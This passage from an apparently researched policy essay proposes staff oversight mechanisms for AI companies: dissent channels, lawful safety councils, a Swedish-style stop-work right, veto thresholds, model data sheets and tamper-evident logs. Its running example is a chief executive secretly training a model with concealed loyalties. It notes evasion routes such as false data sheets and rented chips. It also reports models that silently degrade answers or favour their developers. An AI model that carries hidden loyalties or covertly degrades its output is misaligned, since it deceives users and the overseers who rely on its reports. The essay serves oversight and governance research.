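Even that promise has needed defending. In January 2017 about 1,000 State Department staff signed a dissent message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul warned that the city could fall soon after American troops left. It fell in mid-August. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said he had read and answered the message.

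AI companies have both kinds of dispute. The argument at Google DeepMind over military contracts resembles the diplomats' disputes, and a dissent channel would at least have guaranteed Alex Turner an answer to his proposal before Google signed. A dispute over whether a model has hidden instructions is closer to the reactor case, because it is a question of fact that a panel with access to the training data can investigate.

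### When a staff committee is illegal

An American company that wants to do more than collect complaints might set up an elected staff council, but this can be unlawful. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act prohibits employer-dominated labour organisations, and this ban also impedes works councils. The leading case concerned Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana, with about 200 employees.

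In late 1988 the company, which was losing money, replaced a planned pay rise with lump sums and changed its attendance bonus. After 68 employees signed a petition against the changes, management responded by creating five "action committees" on absenteeism, smoking, internal communication, pay and the bonus. Each had up to six employees and one or two managers. The company decided what the committees would discuss and paid employees for their time on them. In February 1989 the Teamsters union asked the company to recognise it, and management withdrew from the committees until after the election, which the union lost.

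In 1992 the NLRB ruled the committees unlawful, and a federal appeals court agreed two years later. The decision turned on two findings:

- The committees were labour organisations. The Act defines these very broadly as any body in which employees take part and which exists at least partly for "dealing with" the employer about grievances, pay, hours or conditions of work. It does not need members, dues or officers.
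- The company dominated them, because it had created them, set their subjects and could abolish them whenever it liked.

An employer's good intentions were no defence. Congress passed the TEAM Act in 1996 to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed it. Unions had argued that companies would use friendly committees to keep real unions out, and the timing of Electromation's committees shows why they were worried.

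The usual remedy is an order to disband the committee, without a fine, so the rule is a fairly small risk for a company but a larger one for its staff. A council with a carelessly written charter could operate for years until it challenged the chief executive, who could then cite the law as a reason to close it.

### Designing a lawful safety council

Later NLRB decisions leave room for a council with real authority. In a 1993 case about the chemical company DuPont, the NLRB explained that "dealing with" means a pattern in which employees make proposals and management accepts or rejects them. A committee is not doing this if it only shares information or collects ideas, or if it makes decisions by majority vote and the managers on it are a minority with no veto. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the NLRB applied similar reasoning to employee committees at a Texas can factory. The committees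 could halt production and decide many safety and discipline matters, and higher management nearly always accepted their decisions. The NLRB held that they were exercising management's power rather than dealing with management.

American law is therefore kinder to a council that decides than to one that negotiates. An AI company could use this in several ways:

- Limit the subject. The council would deal with whom a model serves, how engineers train it and what evidence supports its release. Pay, hours, discipline and the monitoring of staff would stay outside, because these are conditions of work.
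- Let it decide. On a short list of matters, the council's vote would be final unless the independent directors reversed it in writing. Since the directors are part of the company, lawyers would have to make sure that such reversals stayed rare.
- Choose the members carefully. Staff might elect five of nine by secret ballot. The board's safety committee could name two outside technical experts, and management two of its own people. Management would then need three other votes to win.
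- Put personal protections elsewhere. Members need security from dismissal, and objectors need a right to refuse work. Both are terms of employment, so the board should write them into contracts without negotiating them through the council.

The boundary would be hard to keep. If a new internal model reviews code and also ranks the engineers who wrote it, a discussion of its instructions is partly about working conditions. The council could pass that part to a union if there is one.

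With this design, only the five elected members would risk losing their union rights under the *Yeshiva* ruling. Making the council advisory would remove that risk, but the council could be unlawful under *Electromation* if it regularly made proposals about working conditions.

### Reporting the secret model

Suppose the five engineers work at a company with every internal check that the big AI companies now have or have promised, and one of them decides to speak up. An ombudsperson would be a good person to approach first, because the engineer could learn which channel leads to the board without yet accusing anyone. The engineer could then file an anonymous report, but a team of five offers little anonymity. A chief executive who heard of a complaint would have a one-in-five chance of guessing its author at random, and a better chance after watching how the engineers behaved.

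The route a report takes matters more than the form of the channel. A report that goes to an executive who works for the chief executive may go no further. If it waits for a quarterly update, the directors might not see it for three months, and by then the altered model might have helped to train its successor. A company could prevent both problems by adding one sentence to its policy, requiring that any complaint about the chief executive go directly to the independent board committee on the day it arrives.

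People outside the team might also notice the project. OpenAI's framework describes encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person for access to unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. An auditor could compare the records of computing time with the list of approved training runs, and the private model would appear as a large amount of computing that nobody had approved. The auditor would need to collect the records directly from the computers, because the chief executive's office would leave the project out of any list it prepared.

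None of the reporting channels would stop the work. If the chief executive asked Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for approval, the officer could refuse. A differing professional opinion would bring in a panel able to examine the training data, but the five could finish the work well within 120 days. The staff council described above could halt the run by majority vote once it had credible evidence, if its charter covered secret projects.

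The directors would still decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI, members of the safety committee could take the engineer's evidence straight to the rest of the foundation's board, which can replace the commercial company's directors.

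## Swedish safety representatives and the idea of a staff veto

Under Swedish law, a safety representative, an employee who acts for colleagues on health and safety, can stop dangerous work until the employer fixes the problem or a public authority rules on it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the big AI companies, by contrast, work normally continues while someone considers an employee's objection.

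Chapter 6, section 7 of *The Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977) lets a safety representative stop work that puts an employee's life or health in immediate and serious danger if the employer won't put things right at once. The representative isn't liable to the employer for lost production, and section 10 forbids anyone to hinder representatives in their duties. The stop binds everyone at the workplace, so it goes further than an engineer's refusal of a task on grounds of conscience, which withdraws only that engineer's labour.

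Every workplace with at least five employees should have a safety representative. The local union almost always appoints them, usually for three years. Employees choose their own only where no union has a collective agreement. Sweden had about 96,000 representatives in 2023, according to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by Arbetsmiljöverket, the national work environment authority.

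### One stop, step by step

Suppose a factory lathe is missing the guard over its moving parts, and the supervisor wants to keep using it. The procedure below follows Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*.

1. The representative tells the employer that work on the lathe must stop, and why. They can do this aloud but must also write it down. The form that the paper workers' union Pappers (2024) provides has spaces for the time, management's view and the repairs needed. It also states that the stop applies even if the employer does the job personally.
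2. If the employer agrees, the two sides fix the guard, and work resumes once the representative accepts that the lathe is safe. Nobody has to inform the authority.
3. If the employer disagrees, the employer has to call the authority. An inspector normally visits the same day or the next, although the authority sometimes decides by telephone.
4. The authority either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately.
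5. Either side has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

The third step gives the employer a reason to seek a ruling quickly, because it loses production until it gets one. In most complaint procedures, the work goes on while the employee has to keep pushing for an answer.

### How often representatives use it

Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish work environment authority, handled 112 disputed stops in 2025 and between 76 and 103 in each of the four years before, according to its annual report. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. The authority made 51 inspections over these stops in 2025. In many cases it got the two sides to agree and didn't have to decide. Its published figures don't show how many stops it upheld, and they leave out every stop that the employer accepted.

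That is about one disputed stop a year for every 860 representatives, so letting one representative stop work on the spot has not caused constant stoppages. Fear of falling out with managers may explain some of the restraint. In focus groups for the 2024 report, union participants said this fear makes people hesitate to become representatives.

Nobody appears to have counted how often representatives misuse the power, but the labour court judgment *Dom nr 29/15* (Arbetsdomstolen, 2015) describes one disputed accusation of misuse. In January 2013 the senior safety representative at a bus depot near Stockholm stopped a traffic controller from dealing with drivers, some of whom said the controller insulted them. The authority lifted the stop within two days. The bus company, Arriva, called it an abuse of power and said the representative threatened to stop work over anything he disliked. His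 union denied this and pointed out that the authority later criticised Arriva's rules on abusive treatment.

Arriva then asked the union to remove the representative, which only the union could do. When the union refused, Arriva published its criticism of him on its website. He gave up the post that April and took it back in June. The authority's ruling had ended the stop within days, but the dispute over the representative went on for years.

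### Which conditions an AI company could meet

The Swedish rule works best when everyone can see the danger. An inspector can look at an unguarded lathe and decide in an afternoon, but at the bus depot the two sides disagreed about whether there was any danger. The rule also depends on an outside judge who arrives quickly and has no stake in the outcome. The stop is temporary, so a representative's mistake delays work by a day or two.

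The law itself would rarely apply to an AI model, because it protects people at work from danger to life or health. A company or a government could copy the procedure for other dangers, but its conditions hold to different degrees:

- Training: a temporary stop is practical, because engineers can save a half-trained model and continue later. If a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, two idle days cost $4.8 million, or less if the company finds other work for the chips. The danger is hard to see, since a concealed instruction may be a small part of a huge set of training data.
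- Release: staff know that a release is coming and can point to test results. Waiting two days does little harm. The stop has to come first, though, because a company that has let the public download a model can't get it back.
- Internal use: the company can switch staff back to an older model within hours. Most employees can't see what the newer one is doing, however.

None of these has an inspector who must rule by the next day. An AI company would have to appoint one in advance, and even a good one would need longer than a factory inspector, because checking a model's training data might take weeks.

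### Ferreras's two-chamber firm

The political theorist and sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to give staff a permanent veto over all major decisions. Ferreras (2023), in *Democratizing the Corporation*, proposes that every large firm have two elected chambers, one for shareholders and one for the people who work there. Top managers would need a majority in each chamber to take office and to get their plans approved. Both chambers could hold them to account through a vote of no confidence. The argument runs as follows:

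1. A corporation is a legal device for organising shareholders' money. The firm is larger, because it also includes the people who do the work, and nobody owns it.
2. Those people invest their labour, and the firm's rules govern their daily lives. Customers and neighbours are affected too, but they can rely mainly on the state to regulate the firm.
3. Shareholders can sell and can lose no more than they paid. An employee who loses a job may have to retrain or move house, and may end up in debt.
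4. Countries moved away from despotism by giving the governed a chamber or officers with a veto, such as the tribunes of ancient Rome or the British House of Commons. Firms should do the same.

In Ferreras's view, German codetermination falls short of this because the chair has an extra vote. Even without that vote, the ten shareholder members on a board of 20 would need to win over only one employee member for a majority, whereas they would need six if each side had its own chamber of ten.

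This is a stronger case for giving employees power over their own working lives than for letting them decide whether a model is safe, because most of the people whom a misused model could harm don't work for the company. Ferreras replies in part that employees live among the people affected and deal with them regularly, which is truer of a local factory than of a firm with a billion users. The two chambers are also supposed to have different interests, but those interests might be much the same at an AI company whose engineers own millions of dollars of shares.

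### What could go wrong with a veto

*Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, a comment on the proposal, warns of gridlock. Ferreras answers that both sides need the firm to keep running, so economic pressure will push them to agree, with managers brokering the deal. That is plausible for a dispute about wages, but in a dispute about safety the same pressure would push staff to give in.

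Deadlock also favours whatever is already happening. If staff veto a release, the model stays unreleased, which is usually the cautious result. But if managers need both chambers' approval, staff could refuse every replacement for a chief executive they liked. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated without any such power. A safety veto should therefore apply only to new and risky actions, and never to dismissing an executive, withdrawing a model or repairing a security flaw.

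Representatives could also be captured, since a company may try to buy their goodwill, as Volkswagen did. The number of votes needed for a veto affects who would find capture easiest. If five of nine representatives must object, a chief executive can prevent a veto by winning over five of them. If three are enough, the chief executive must win over seven, but a rival company or a foreign government needs only three to hold up every decision subject to the veto.

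A company that stops may also lose ground to competitors that don't. The same comment argues that the structure of the economy produced firms that put shareholders first, so "good" firms need special protection. This objection is serious for a veto that delays a model by six months, but weak for a two-day stop. It barely applies when the question is whether a model secretly serves the chief executive, because that deception gives the company no advantage over its rivals.

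Leaders may find it easier to avoid a veto than to defeat it. They could call a training run an experiment, divide it into pieces too small to need approval, or give it to a contractor. Ferreras would let many subcontracted workers vote, which would close part of this gap. AI agents doing the same work would have no vote and might never object. It would be worth copying the sentence on the Swedish union's form that binds the employer personally, and adding wording that covers contractors and AI agents.

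### How many objections should it take?

Suppose that staff elect nine representatives to review important decisions. Each objects to a truly dangerous decision with probability 0.6 and to a harmless one with probability 0.2, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them object is then C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), where *p* is 0.6 or 0.2 and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Adding up the chances for every *k* at or above the threshold gives these results:

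| Objections needed | Dangerous decisions stopped | Harmless decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% | 87% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% |
| 4 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 73% | 2% |

If 10 decisions in 100 are dangerous, a threshold of three stops nearly all 10 but also about 24 harmless ones. A threshold of five stops about seven dangerous decisions and two harmless ones. Five looks better for a permanent veto, because a company that had 24 harmless decisions blocked would soon abolish the veto.

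Suppose instead that three objections only pause a decision, and an outside judge who is right nine times in ten then settles it. The company would permanently block about nine of the dangerous decisions and two of the harmless ones. The other harmless decisions would only be delayed until the judge ruled. A low threshold followed by a quick ruling therefore does better than a high threshold alone, if the judge is this accurate.

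Everything above assumes that the representatives judge independently. Colleagues who like the same chief executive, own the same shares and read the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes. If loyalty to the chief executive runs high half the time, each representative might object to a dangerous decision with probability 0.3 during those periods and 0.9 otherwise. The average is still 0.6, but a threshold of five now stops 55% of dangerous decisions instead of 73%, and a threshold of three stops 77% instead of 97%. If all nine always voted the same way, they would stop 60% of dangerous decisions and 20% of harmless ones at any threshold, the same as one person would.

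Shared ignorance is an even bigger problem. If the chief executive hides half of the dangerous decisions from all nine representatives, they could stop at most the other half, even if one vote were enough for a veto. Electing more representatives wouldn't help unless some of them had a different source of information. It would be better to choose people from different teams, let some of them bring in outside experts, and collect their votes before they discuss the decision.

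### Designing a stop for AI work

A company that wanted to adapt the Swedish rule would have to settle six matters in advance:

- Trigger: the rule should name particular actions, such as starting a large training run, changing whose interests a model serves, releasing a model or giving a few people exclusive access to one. A general reference to "danger" would lead to arguments like the one at the bus depot.
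- Threshold: one representative could stop work for two days, and three of the nine could extend this to 30. A permanent ban should need a ruling from someone else.
- Time limit: the stop should end on a fixed date unless the judge extends it. The clock should not run while the company is withholding evidence, or executives could simply wait.
- Adjudicator: the judge needs technical staff, access to training data and a budget that the chief executive can't cut. A government body would be more independent than a panel that the board appoints, but the board could set up its panel sooner.
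- Protection: representatives should not risk dismissal or have to pay for the delay. The same should apply to the engineer who alerted them, who is likely to be in more danger.
- Emergency override: a company under cyberattack may need to change a model at once. Two independent directors could allow this, with a full record going to the judge the next day. The chief executive should not be able to use the override alone.

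The company could adjust the threshold and time limit after a year or two of experience. The adjudicator matters more, because without one executives could ignore the staff body if it were only advisory, and nobody could correct its decisions if it had a veto.

### Stopping the secret model

Suppose the chief executive's company has 3,000 employees and nine elected representatives. The chance that one of the five engineers is a representative is 1.5%. It would be about 10% if there were one representative for every 50 employees, which is closer to the Swedish idea of having a representative in the workplace. Either way, the stop would probably depend on one of the five telling a representative, who could then order the stop without revealing the engineer's name.

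The representative could stop the work for two days without proof, based on a credible report that engineers were changing whose interests the model served. Calling a lawful strike in Britain takes far longer than two days.

The chief executive could then dispute the stop, but only by explaining the secret project to an outside judge, who could ask for the training data. The alternative would be to ignore the stop and ask five engineers to break a rule in front of one another.

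Under the Swedish procedure, nobody has to tell the authority about a stop that the employer accepts. The chief executive's best move might therefore be to accept the stop, apologise for a misunderstanding and start again a month later with five different engineers. To prevent this, an AI company should send every stop to the adjudicator, including those that management accepts, and the adjudicator should keep a copy of the training data.

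Stopping the work would not remove the chief executive. In Ferreras's firm, the staff chamber could call for a vote of no confidence once it had the evidence. Staff could dismiss a chief executive whom the shareholders still supported if one chamber's vote were enough. If dismissal required both chambers, a founder who controlled the shareholders' chamber would stay in office but would still need the staff's approval for any new plan.

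## Proposals for a staff right to know how models are used and instructed

A staff right to know would let employees at an AI company see what its strongest models do and whose instructions they follow. Few employees can see this now, whereas a Swedish safety representative can see an unguarded lathe from across the factory floor. Without this information, staff could have a veto, a right to stop work and a vote on the chief executive, and never use them. Researchers and former employees have proposed many ways for AI companies to disclose more, but most of these proposals would inform the public or the government, not the staff.

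Concealed instructions and exclusive access both limit how many people know about a project. Some insiders also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's safety filters (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

Automated research could shrink the group further. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model made its staff about four times as productive on average. At that rate, a project that once needed 20 engineers would need five, so 15 fewer people would know about it and be able to object.

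### How many people need to know

Suppose each person who learns of a secret project has a 5% chance of objecting. If *n* people know and each decides independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

| People who know | Chance of at least one objection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

But colleagues rarely decide independently, and the same would be true of nine elected representatives. Suppose each person would object with probability 0.10 in half of all companies, and nobody would dare to object in the other half. The average would still be 0.05, but the chance that at least one of 100 people in a company would object would be only 50%, and telling more people could not raise it.

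People in a large group may also assume that somebody else will speak up. If each person's probability of objecting fell to 0.005 when 100 people were told instead of ten, the chance of at least one objection would be 39%, no better than with ten. But one objection can encourage others.

It also matters who chooses the people. A chief executive would pick engineers who seem unlikely to object. If five engineers each have a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is only 5%. Adding 40 colleagues whom the chief executive did not choose, each with a 5% chance of objecting, raises this to 88%. Even then, somebody has to act on the objection, and OpenAI's executives ignored the two employees who warned them about monitoring.

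### Who the proposals would inform

The best-known demand from AI companies' own staff was for protection, not information. Four of the people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 still worked at OpenAI and stayed anonymous. The signatories described employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable" and asked companies for four promises:

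- Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay or shares that people had already earned.
- To provide an anonymous reporting process, which SB 53 has since partly required.
- To let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

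These promises would help an employee who already knew something, but would not help that employee's colleagues find out.

Four months after the letter, one of its signatories, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed disclosure measures with the policy analyst Dean Ball. They had disagreed about an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but they agreed on the four measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A company would announce when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. It would also publish the goals it trains its models to follow and its case for thinking them safe, and whistleblowers would be protected. Ball and Kokotajlo worried that without these measures, only AI companies and a few senior officials might know about the most capable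 systems.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues also wanted companies to share how they use their computing power, which could expose a secret training run. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) focused on internal use. It recommended written rules on who may use an internal model and for what, an internal board to approve such uses, and disclosure to selected outsiders such as governments.

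The proposals of 2026 are more specific. Charnock and colleagues list questions that a company should answer every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changes significantly. These include how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. When they chose four questions to prioritise, they kept the one about human review but dropped the one about access. That is a pity, because a model that only a few people can use might be the clearest sign of a secret project.

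Delaney and colleagues provide a template for the risk reports that Californian, New York and European rules call for. They treat insiders who steal, misuse or maliciously alter a model as one of two main threats, and want companies to count the people at each level of access. They would send this part of the report to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could give malicious insiders a roadmap. This makes sense if the insider is a junior engineer, but a chief executive can influence what the annex says, and the staff who could correct it never see it.

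Governments may not fill that gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share intelligence about threats to models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. That incentive is much weaker if the developer's chief executive is an ally of the president.

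The most radical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes "total research transparency", under which anyone could see almost all the code, prompts and experiments of every leading AI project. The plan argues that companies can easily conceal part of the training process today by declining to show it. With public records of every step, outsiders could trace a hidden loyalty in a model back to the people who put it there. A METR staff member welcomed the idea in Planned Obsolescence's *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, but called it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out most of the value of the companies' intellectual property.

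| Proposal | What the company discloses | To whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | Nothing new | Staff may tell the board, regulators, experts and the public | The company |
| Ball and Kokotajlo | New capabilities, training goals, safety arguments | The public | The company or the law |
| Davidson and colleagues | Capabilities, model instructions, use of computing power | Several independent parties | The company, then government through contracts and law |
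| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Internal uses and safeguards | An internal board and selected outsiders | Mainly the company |
| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, uses, safeguards, access, share of computing | Public summary, with details for auditors and regulators | The company, and regulators where the law requires reports |
| Delaney and colleagues | Risks from models and from insiders | Regulators, with a partial public summary | Regulators |
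| *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* | Nearly all research, including prompts and logs | Everyone | The US and Chinese governments |

Staff could read whatever a company published, but none of these proposals would give ordinary employees a right to see what it withheld, and SB 53 doesn't give them one.

### What companies publish, and the exceptions

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less published the documents that describe how their models should behave. It urges other companies to do the same and governments to consider requiring it. The AI Futures Project is confident that outsiders would notice anything sinister in OpenAI's document. That is probably right, but a company that wanted its model to have a hidden loyalty would be very unlikely to describe it in a published document.

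The documents also have exceptions. OpenAI says the public version of its Model Spec may leave out some details but is consistent with how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones, so a private model for an executive might not be covered.

In June 2026 Anthropic showed how a company can depart from Claude's published constitution without retraining a model. Under the constitution, the model should help as well as it can or be open about where it is holding back. The system card for Anthropic's Fable model, a technical report published with the release, disclosed that a classifier would detect people using Fable to develop rival language models and that the system would then silently make Fable's answers worse. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system to visibly hand such requests to an older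 model.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company can apply such a change to a single person and reverse it within hours, so outsiders would struggle to notice it. Forethought suggests that companies publish a "system spec" covering the model and its prompts and filters, and pledge not to make hidden changes. An employee who found a hidden change could then blow the whistle on the company for breaking its pledge.

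Even complete instructions would not reveal every bias. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, as Forethought recounts in its research agenda on secret loyalties. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins. The models that So and Imas tested also favoured the chief executive without being told to. Staff would therefore need test results as well as instructions. One simple test is to ask a model the same question twice, changing only who benefits from the answer.

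At least 200 Anthropic employees receive unredacted risk reports, which seems like enough people to act as a check. But they see only what each report contains, and the chief executive helps to approve it. The transparency rules that Anthropic has proposed for the industry would require companies to publish their safety frameworks and describe their whistleblowing procedures, but would not give staff access to any additional information.

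Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but they still depend on the company for information. For a 2026 report on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had to submit questions that were obviously related to the report's subject. According to Planned Obsolescence, lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

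### The Hazard Communication Standard

American workers already have a right to know about dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued the Hazard Communication Standard for manufacturers in 1983 and later extended it to almost every industry. It works as follows:

1. The company that makes or imports a chemical assesses its hazards.
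2. That company labels the container and writes a safety data sheet on the ingredients, health effects, precautions and first aid.
3. The employer lists the hazardous chemicals on site and lets workers read the data sheets during their shift.
4. The employer trains workers before they start using the chemicals, and again when a new hazard arrives.

A manufacturer can keep a chemical's exact identity off the safety data sheet if it is a trade secret, but the sheet must say so and still describe the hazards. In a medical emergency, the manufacturer must tell the treating doctor or nurse the identity immediately. Otherwise, a health professional, an exposed worker or the worker's representative can request it in writing, but must explain the health reason and sign a confidentiality agreement. If the manufacturer refuses, the person who made the request can take the dispute to OSHA. The original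 rule let only health professionals ask, but a federal appeals court rejected that limit in 1985 in a case that the steelworkers' union brought.

The evidence of its effect is mixed. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that nearly 30% of employers had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of what they read on data sheets. This is encouraging because workers had no veto over the chemicals, though employers reported the figure themselves. A review for OSHA in the early 1990s found that only 11% of the sheets were accurate in all four areas it checked, and in another study workers understood about 60% of the safety information. The effect on disease is hard to measure because some chemicals take decades to make people ill.

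An AI company could write a sheet, similar to a chemical safety data sheet, for every model it trains or uses internally. The sheet would state whose interests the model puts first when they conflict, who can use it and for what, how it performed in tests, and who approved the latest change. If the company had trained a model to favour somebody, it would have to disclose that, but it could keep the method secret, as chemical makers can with their recipes. A staff representative with a specific concern could read the full instructions under a confidentiality agreement, and an outsider would settle disputes over access.

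The comparison is weaker on enforcement. A factory that buys a drum of solvent can have it tested, and OSHA can fine employers who hide the sheets. In the test case, the company that writes the sheet is also the employer, and its chief executive wants the sheet to be false. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a company's reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead. That view is reasonable for a company but much too hopeful for an executive with a secret to protect. Still, a false sheet would give the five engineers evidence of a written lie, which is easier to prove than a vague betrayal of the company.

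### What the secrecy protects

Every extra reader could also leak. If each reader had a 0.001 probability per year of passing secrets to a rival or a foreign government, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 readers and 95% with 3,000. The chance of an objection is already 99% with 100 independent readers, so telling the whole company would barely improve it while making a leak almost certain. These probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that a right to know need not give every employee access to all the information.

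The damage also depends on what leaks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, and 14% under its strictest security regime. The plan accepts the higher figure because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects, but few companies would voluntarily make that choice.

Staff can learn whom a model serves without seeing its algorithms. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets that would help a rival copy a system from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The identity of the person a model favours belongs in the second group. Computing use is harder to classify, because competitors could infer from a sudden increase that a new model is coming and speed up their own work. Sharing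 each project's total only within the company would reduce that risk.

Usage logs raise a privacy problem because they contain other people's conversations. A customer may have asked about an illness, or a manager about a planned dismissal. Staff checking for misuse could usually work from records of which model someone used, for what kind of task and on whose authority, and would need a specific reason to read the conversations themselves.

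Classified contracts are the hardest case. Google's Gemini now runs on classified networks, and an engineer without a security clearance cannot lawfully read how a military customer instructs a model there. A chief executive could exploit this restriction by describing a private project as classified. The company could at least tell staff how many classified models it has and how much computing power they use. Someone with a clearance could then confirm that each model has a real government customer.

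Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. Sharing the findings only with staff would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Cleared panels and tamper-proof logs

A panel of vetted employees could read material that cannot be shared with the whole staff. Forty members would be enough to make an objection likely if they acted independently. The company could draw them by lot from employees who pass a background check and replace a quarter of them every six months, so that the chief executive could not choose them or spend years winning them over. Members who handle classified work would need government clearances, which would let officials exclude critics. At a listed company, members would also be limited in what they could tell colleagues, much as employee directors are.

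The panel would need records that the chief executive could not quietly rewrite. Engineers can build a log that exposes tampering:

1. Whenever someone trains, alters or opens access to a model, the system records who did it, when, and how much computing power it took.
2. The system calculates a fingerprint, a short code that depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it.
3. Every hour it sends the latest fingerprint to the panel, an independent director and an outside auditor.
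4. If somebody later changes an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes too and no longer matches the copies.

The log reveals changes but does not prevent them, so "tamper-proof" is slightly exaggerated. It also can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or that no entries were left out. To check that, the auditor would have to compare the log with a separate measurement, such as the electricity the chips used.

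The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make most such records public, while keeping the models' weights in a closed database and capping all outgoing data at about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the entire connection would need almost 12 days to copy a terabyte, roughly the size of a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. The connection's traffic would also be on public record, so someone might notice the theft.

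A panel of 40 could not read millions of log entries without AI help, which should come from an older model or another company's.

### The secret model under a right to know

Suppose the chief executive's company has 3,000 employees, a data sheet for every model, a panel of 40 and a log of this kind. The chance that one of the five engineers sits on the panel is about 6%. But the panel wouldn't need a tip, because the log would show a large training run for a model that has no data sheet.

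The chief executive could have the engineers write a false sheet that describes the project as security work. A panel member who asked for the training data might still find the concealed instructions, as the teams with access to such data did in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The chief executive could instead rent chips from another company, so that the log would not record their use. But the model's weights would then have to be copied outside the company, and somebody in finance would see the bill.

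The third step of the plan, in which the altered model replaces the standard one, would be harder to hide. The data sheet could include a fingerprint of the approved model's weights, and a program that the chief executive doesn't control could check the model against it at each start. A mismatch would not reveal what had changed, but it would give the panel a reason to ask.

The panel members could object more safely than the five engineers, because asking questions would be their job and their information would come from the log. They would probably also object more often than one time in twenty. A right to know would not let them halt the work, so they would have to take their evidence to someone with a stop-work right like the Swedish one. They would have to go to the board to get the chief executive dismissed, and could give the directors the log entries and training data instead of a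 report that the altered model had helped write.
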